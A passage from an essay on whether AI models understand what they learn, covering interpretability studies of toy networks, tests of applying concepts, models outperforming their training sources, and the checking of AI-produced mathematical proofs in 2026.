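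Other researchers have confirmed much of this. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result for 113, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that learned the sums from images. But another method, nicknamed "pizza", also places numbers on circles and combines them differently. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the trigonometric formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores from the pizza method, so a good fit to the formula doesn't show which method a network uses. Either method would be a general procedure rather than a list of memorised answers.

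These are all toy networks. Nanda's was trained on sums rather than text, one exact rule covered every sum it was given, and it went through the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Its success is no evidence that a language model has worked out the principles of medicine. But it does show that a network rewarded only for fitting its data can acquire more than the frequencies in that data, because this one was trained only to predict the answer and learned a way to calculate it.

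Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that the network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding because it has one procedure that unifies many facts, relies on true principles of geometry and extends to new cases. But a pocket calculator also has a general procedure for adding, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. The network differs from the calculator because nobody wrote its procedure. That may make the skill its own by Block's standard, but a skill can belong to a system without amounting to understanding. The network has at most one of the abilities on Hills's list, that of drawing the right conclusion in new cases. It can't explain an answer or follow an explanation.

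### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the motion of planets. It predicted accurately, but they found no sign in it of the law behind its data. They simulated ten million sequences of planets in orbit, with up to ten planets around each sun, and wrote the positions out as tokens. The network, which had 109 million weights and was of the type used for language models, learned to predict the next position. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

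Kepler could also predict orbits, because he knew that they were ellipses. Newton's law explained the ellipses and could answer other questions as well, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A learner that had found this law while predicting orbits should need very little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

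They then repeated the experiment with 10,000 solar systems. To find the law of gravitation that the network's answers implied, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When they gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, it predicted the forces well, and the same program recovered Newton's law from its answers.

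A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy sun, so it might be unfair to ask a network to work out these forces from the orbit alone. In the larger experiment, however, the network also received two of the true forces from each test system. The masses in a system never change, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

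The experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without grasping the law that produced the data. It doesn't show that the network learned only surface patterns. People can predict where a planet will be next week without knowing about forces, and Kepler understood something about orbits before anyone had the law of gravitation.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests that the result depends on how researchers set up the training. In the original experiment, the network had to choose each coordinate from about 7,000 numbered intervals. In the follow-up, networks predicted coordinates as continuous quantities and learned from slightly noisy positions so that small errors would not build up. These networks fitted ellipses to the orbits. When the researchers also limited the networks' input to the most recent positions, they developed representations of Newton's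 forces. A network with a long record of past positions can fit a curve through them, but with only the last few it has to use how the planet's motion is changing.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board position, trained a network on 100 examples and had it predict the number for other sequences of moves. If the network relied on the board, it should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same position. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), a network previously trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A network of the same type with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

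These scores are compatible with the work on Othello-GPT because the two sets of experiments tested different things. Changing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves, so it uses the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network also uses the board when it has to learn something new from a few examples. They found that it mostly doesn't, whereas a person who could picture the board would use the same picture for both tasks. When they had a network reconstruct the board, it often misplaced some discs, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

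### Concepts that models define but misapply

In language models, a similar gap appears between stating an idea and using it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will catch the mistake. But a model might misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, and so pass the exam without having the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

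"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to judge whether an example was an instance of it, produce an instance that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

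The models failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce an instance and 40% of the editing tasks. For judging examples, Mancoridis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. Guessing is wrong half the time, so the models got about 27.5% of these questions wrong. Results varied between models. When asked to produce an instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

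In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this sort of inconsistency more widely by asking models to produce examples and then judge them in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its examples about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before it answers. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to questions it had made up, its grades were wrong about a third of the time.

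These results are a good reason not to accept a correct definition as proof that a model has a concept. It is less clear how different models are from people. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that anyone who can define a concept well can also use it, but they support this with examples rather than human scores on the same tasks. People sometimes define things they can't apply. Alice could repeat what she had read about ammonia in her textbook, and plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy but don't notice it in a friend's story. Testing people who had given correct definitions would have shown how much of the gap between defining and applying a concept is peculiar to models.

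The seven models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for current models, and nobody seems to have repeated the original test on 2026 models. *PotARCin* (2026) extends the idea to abstract visual puzzles, testing whether a model that has found a puzzle's rule can also define it, recognise, produce and edit examples of it, and apply it in reverse.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) looks for the same kind of gap in reasoning about other people's minds. It compares questions about a character's state of mind with questions that require a model to apply that knowledge. The gap was large on one set of stories. On another, it was at most 8.5 percentage points and in one case slightly reversed. On a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. The researchers also tried to close the gap, for example by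 asking for step-by-step reasoning or supplying worked examples, and partly succeeded. A gap that varies this much between tasks and models is probably not an inevitable result of learning from text.

### Several mechanisms at once

A model trained on prediction uses more than statistics to add modulo 113, and so does Othello-GPT to choose a move. The claim that prediction leaves only statistics is closer to the truth when a language model recites a passage word for word. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues found evidence that models recite with partly separate weights. Beckmann and Queloz report that the team identified and removed weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models then lost much of their ability to recite text and to answer factual questions from memory, but they could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage they were given almost as well as before.

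Most of what people ask of a language model requires something between recitation and calculation. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimates that the sum is about 92, other parts work out that it ends in 5, or in 95, and together they produce 95. No child learns to add this way, and each part on its own looks like a rough trick. But the combination works for sums the model has never seen, so the model isn't just recalling memorised sums.

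The parts of such a mixture can differ greatly in quality. When the same model completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, a crude association with the words "plays" and "sport" makes every sport more likely. A separate pathway that depends on his name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely, which is more like knowing a fact about him. We can't tell from the answer "basketball" how much each pathway contributed.

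Sometimes a worse mechanism in a model overrides a better one. Researchers have found a part of a language model that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, whatever their subject. But the model is still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, because other parts respond to how plausible the sentences are. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simple rules are good enough when few squares are left. So a researcher who finds the right procedure inside a model still has to check that the model uses it for the question at hand.

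People also rely on shortcuts, and they too tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models in that they can notice a shortcut and override it, and they look for a few principles that explain many things. They think models have little central control over the mechanisms that compete to produce an answer, and compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. Some members may understand arithmetic well, but the quality of the answer depends on which member replies, so it may not make much sense to ask whether the committee as a whole understands arithmetic.

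## Whether a learner can go beyond its sources

A student who copies from an answer key can't score higher than the key, and she has nothing to write when the key omits a question. If language models depended on their texts in this way, they would never outperform the best of the people they learned from, and they would fail on every problem that nobody had solved in writing. Researchers can test both predictions, and events in 2026 produced much evidence about the second.

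### Outplaying the teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the first prediction with chess. They trained three small language models to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess. Each model's training data included only games between players rated at or below a limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 (stronger players have higher ratings). The researchers did not give the models the rules or show them a board, and each game's final result was the only information about which moves were good.

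The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, which put the first nearly 500 points above the best players it had learned from. The third was no better than the best players it had learned from.

An invented example shows how errors can average out. Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the rest blunder in six different ways, 10% each. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4. If it chooses moves at random with these probabilities, it will blunder as often as they do. But developers can change a setting called temperature, τ, which adjusts the probabilities before the model chooses:

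P_τ(move) = P(move)^(1/τ) ÷ the sum of P(m)^(1/τ) over all moves m

When the temperature τ is 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5 the best move's probability rises to 0.73, and at 0.25 to 0.98. The chess models reached their ratings of 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays the move with the highest probability. In effect, the players vote on each move, and blunders lose because the votes for them are spread across different moves.

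The method works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature will fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues think something similar held back their third model. In common positions, players' moves varied less in the games with the higher rating limits. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000.

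A learner can also combine what different teachers know. For example, three historians might answer questions that each have ten possible answers. Each historian knows the answers to a different third of the questions and guesses at the rest, so each gets about 40% right. On any question, one historian knows the answer and the other two guess, so the right answer has an average probability of 0.4 and each wrong one about 0.07. A learner that always picks the most probable answer would get every question right.

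So a model can be better than any of its sources. But in both invented examples, somebody already knew the best move or the right answer, and the learner only had to pick it out. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert, or that lowering the temperature produces new abstract reasoning.

### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can take a model further, because the check provides information that no text contained. For example, if a model writes a program and the program works, the model learns something about its attempt that nobody could have written down beforehand. AlphaZero, a chess system that learned by playing against itself, is the clearest case. It had no human games to imitate, so it was not limited by the skill of human players, and it far surpassed earlier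 champion programs.

Starting from human text affects what a language model can learn from a checker. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem. In 1,000 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it succeeds, training makes the successful approach more likely, and harder problems of the same sort may come within reach. If its chance had been one in a billion, all 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed, and training would have had no success to reward. Human text therefore helps determine which problems the model can learn from at first, but it doesn't limit what the model can eventually solve.

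This kind of training also needs a reliable check. Mathematicians have one in Lean, a programming language in which they can write a proof as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof's steps against basic axioms and looks for gaps. Nobody has such a check for whether a fringe physics paper is worth reading.

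Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take experts a long time, and AI systems did it badly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this changed in the summer of 2026. In early September Anthropic announced that a swarm of its AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation worked. Models that can translate proofs this way can check their own work on research mathematics.

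### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne defend the second prediction. They argue that models appear to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down new solutions, and that models fail when a question is really new.

Their main example is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host has put a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch to B. She should switch. The chance that the car is in A is still 1/3, so the chance that it is in B is now 2/3.

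In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised the contestant to switch to improve her odds, although she could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed the glass doors online in the meantime, or that developers had added a correction by hand.

In April 2025 they gave 20 models, including ChatGPT o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a new version in which the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted.

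Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and excluded four as unsuitable. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car. The usual advice is wrong for someone who wants a goat, because the probability of finding one is 2/3 in A and only 1/3 in B. One person sensibly chose C, where the goat was already visible.

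The difference is striking, but some of it may come from the experiment's design. The people had just heard the ordinary solution, so they had reason to suspect that the apocalypse was there to change it. Two of the rejected replies, a bare "yes" and a bare refusal to switch, may have come from people who hadn't thought about the goat's value. A contestant who agrees to play this game might still want the car, so the models' advice was defensible, but they all failed to ask which prize the contestant wanted.

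Collins and Thorne's explanation of the glass doors may be right, but they report another case that doesn't fit it well. Collins invented a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this version perfectly, though it is unlikely anyone had written about it. Collins and Thorne say it remains a puzzle how ChatGPT did this.

They expected models to answer the apocalypse question differently within a year or two of publication, because people would have discussed it by then. A model that had simply become better at reasoning would also answer it differently, so a changed answer wouldn't show which explanation was right. A better test would use new puzzles every year and keep them secret until all the models had answered. If scores rose from year to year, people's discussions of those puzzles couldn't be the reason.

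Collins and Thorne have simpler evidence that models sometimes follow familiar text when they should follow the question. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, a variation on Schrödinger's thought experiment, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%. Hardly anyone would make this mistake about a dead cat, although people also answer questions they expected instead of the ones they heard.

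### The same questions in different words

A model might do well on a public exam because it has seen the questions before. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o reword 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each question: a paraphrase, and an indirect version that described the main people or things in the question without naming them.

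On average, six models got 61.5% of the original questions right, 56.4% of the paraphrases and 54.5% of the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each scored 14.6 points lower on the indirect versions than on the originals, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher. The largest losses were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each.

Familiar wording evidently helped some of the models, but most of their ability didn't depend on it. Guessing would get 25% of four-option questions right. The average model beat that by 36.5 points on the originals and 29.5 points on the indirect versions, so it kept about four-fifths of its advantage. The indirect questions also require an extra step, which could make them harder for people too.

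The results are rough. Each subject had only about 17 questions, and the paper gives the average loss as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, which suggests a possible problem in how the researchers collected its answers.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is a better test than a reworded one, if it really is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him. On that site "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers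 that he had missed.

A year later, OpenAI made a much larger claim. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

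The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third.

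Even a complete Lean proof proves only the statement written in its code. Someone still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians were asking about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the October results.

A similar question came up about the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI released a solution to the problem on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared its Lean code with the written paper and found they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

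Outside experts have checked two later results more thoroughly. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is the first half of a famous problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied.

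The other is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean code that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers.

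These results refute the simple form of the second prediction. Many of the October claims may turn out to be wrong, but no published text contained a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for Claude to repeat. A model also could not find such proofs by trying every possibility, because even a proof with 100 steps and only ten options at each would leave 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took between one and 20 million tokens, so the model must have been very good at choosing which steps to try.

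How the model became good at this is less clear. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI has not even named the model, so outsiders can't say how much each part of its training contributed.

The proofs also rely heavily on earlier human work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. He guesses that the second half of the problem is still far off because nobody has laid similar groundwork for it. If he is right, models go beyond their sources most easily where people have already done much of the work, as human mathematicians do.

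Collins and Thorne could reply that they already accept that machines may contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, so this exception may apply to them. But it is a large exception, and "set puzzles" is a poor description of some of these problems. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said people valued problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because solving them would need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which quotes him, warns that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

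### What the model added

When people and a model work together, it can be hard to say what the model contributed. Suppose biologists study an enzyme for four years, give a model all their unpublished notes, and ask what the enzyme does. The model proposes an answer that turns out to be right. If the answer was already in the notes, the model only repeated it, but if the notes contained the evidence and the biologists hadn't seen what followed from it, the model made the inference.

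A third possibility is that the notes made the answer obvious to any specialist. To find out, the biologists could give the same notes to several specialists who hadn't heard the answer. The less these specialists could get from the notes, the more the model contributed.

We judge newcomers to a field in much the same way. A doctoral student may work on a problem her supervisor chose, using a method he suggested and his unpublished results. Her examiners want to know what she added. They don't expect her to have invented her concepts or collected all her evidence herself. A critic who demanded that of a model would have to say that hardly any living scientist has contributed anything.

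By this test GPT-5 contributed no mathematics to the ten Erdős problems, though finding a paper that an expert has missed is useful. Claude contributed much of the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but not all of it. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge set the direction of the research and Claude proposed key ideas for combining existing methods. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he isn't an independent witness, although his account also reduces his own credit.

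OpenAI's October results look less dependent on human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. But a single prompt can contain a decisive hint, and Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

The Navier–Stokes solution shows why such records matter. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem, and they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the model deserves credit only for what it added to their ideas, and someone would have to compare their notes with the finished proof to find out how much that was. Unless the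 notes already contained a complete proof, the model would still have gone beyond them.

### Having a proof and understanding it

A person who proves a theorem usually understands why it is true, so we tend to treat a new proof as evidence of understanding. But in 2026 mathematicians got correct proofs that nobody could explain. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand some of the methods in his proof. The physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

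These people can know that a theorem is true without understanding why, like the boy who knew only that faulty wiring had burned down his house. They can also use the theorem. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work simpler, although nobody had verified it yet and he wasn't sure anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his remarks from the Financial Times, also quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who thinks mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is true.

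Mathematicians had a milder form of this problem before AI. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of one kind of algebraic structure, and the proof classifying them all is tens of thousands of pages long. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. Similarly, the physics article's 99 authors each relied on results they couldn't vouch for. But each part of the classification had human authors who could be expected to understand it, while parts of a model's proof may have had no such authors.

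The remaining question is whether the model understands its proof. To find a proof, it must draw correct conclusions in cases that no text has worked through, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. The network that learned to add modulo 113 could do this too, but only for one kind of sum. The mathematical results cover many fields, so they are much better evidence of this ability. They provide less evidence about whether a model can explain what it has done.

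One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the notes she sent him on the night of the release. She found that the paper had irrelevant citations, used earlier work in ways it didn't justify, and was impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked an AI model called Astra for reasonable statements of two properties of a central construction, it produced them by combining claims from all over the paper.

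One model wrote a very poor explanation of a proof, and another could improve part of it. Neither fact shows whether the first model understood the proof, since people who understand a subject can write about it badly.

A later discovery raises a similar doubt. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays a New Scientist report from 4 December that one of OpenAI's proofs, meant for one problem, also solves a harder one about the minimum complexity of circuits that carry out certain computations. Outside researchers noticed this after publication. We might expect a mathematician who understood the proof to have pointed this out, although people also overlook consequences of their own theorems.

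Experimenters could test a model's understanding more directly by removing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking the model which step of the proof now fails, or by asking it to use the same idea on a related unsolved problem. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. If a model could do the same with the ideas in its own proofs, that would be much better evidence of understanding than Lean's confirmation that the proofs are correct.
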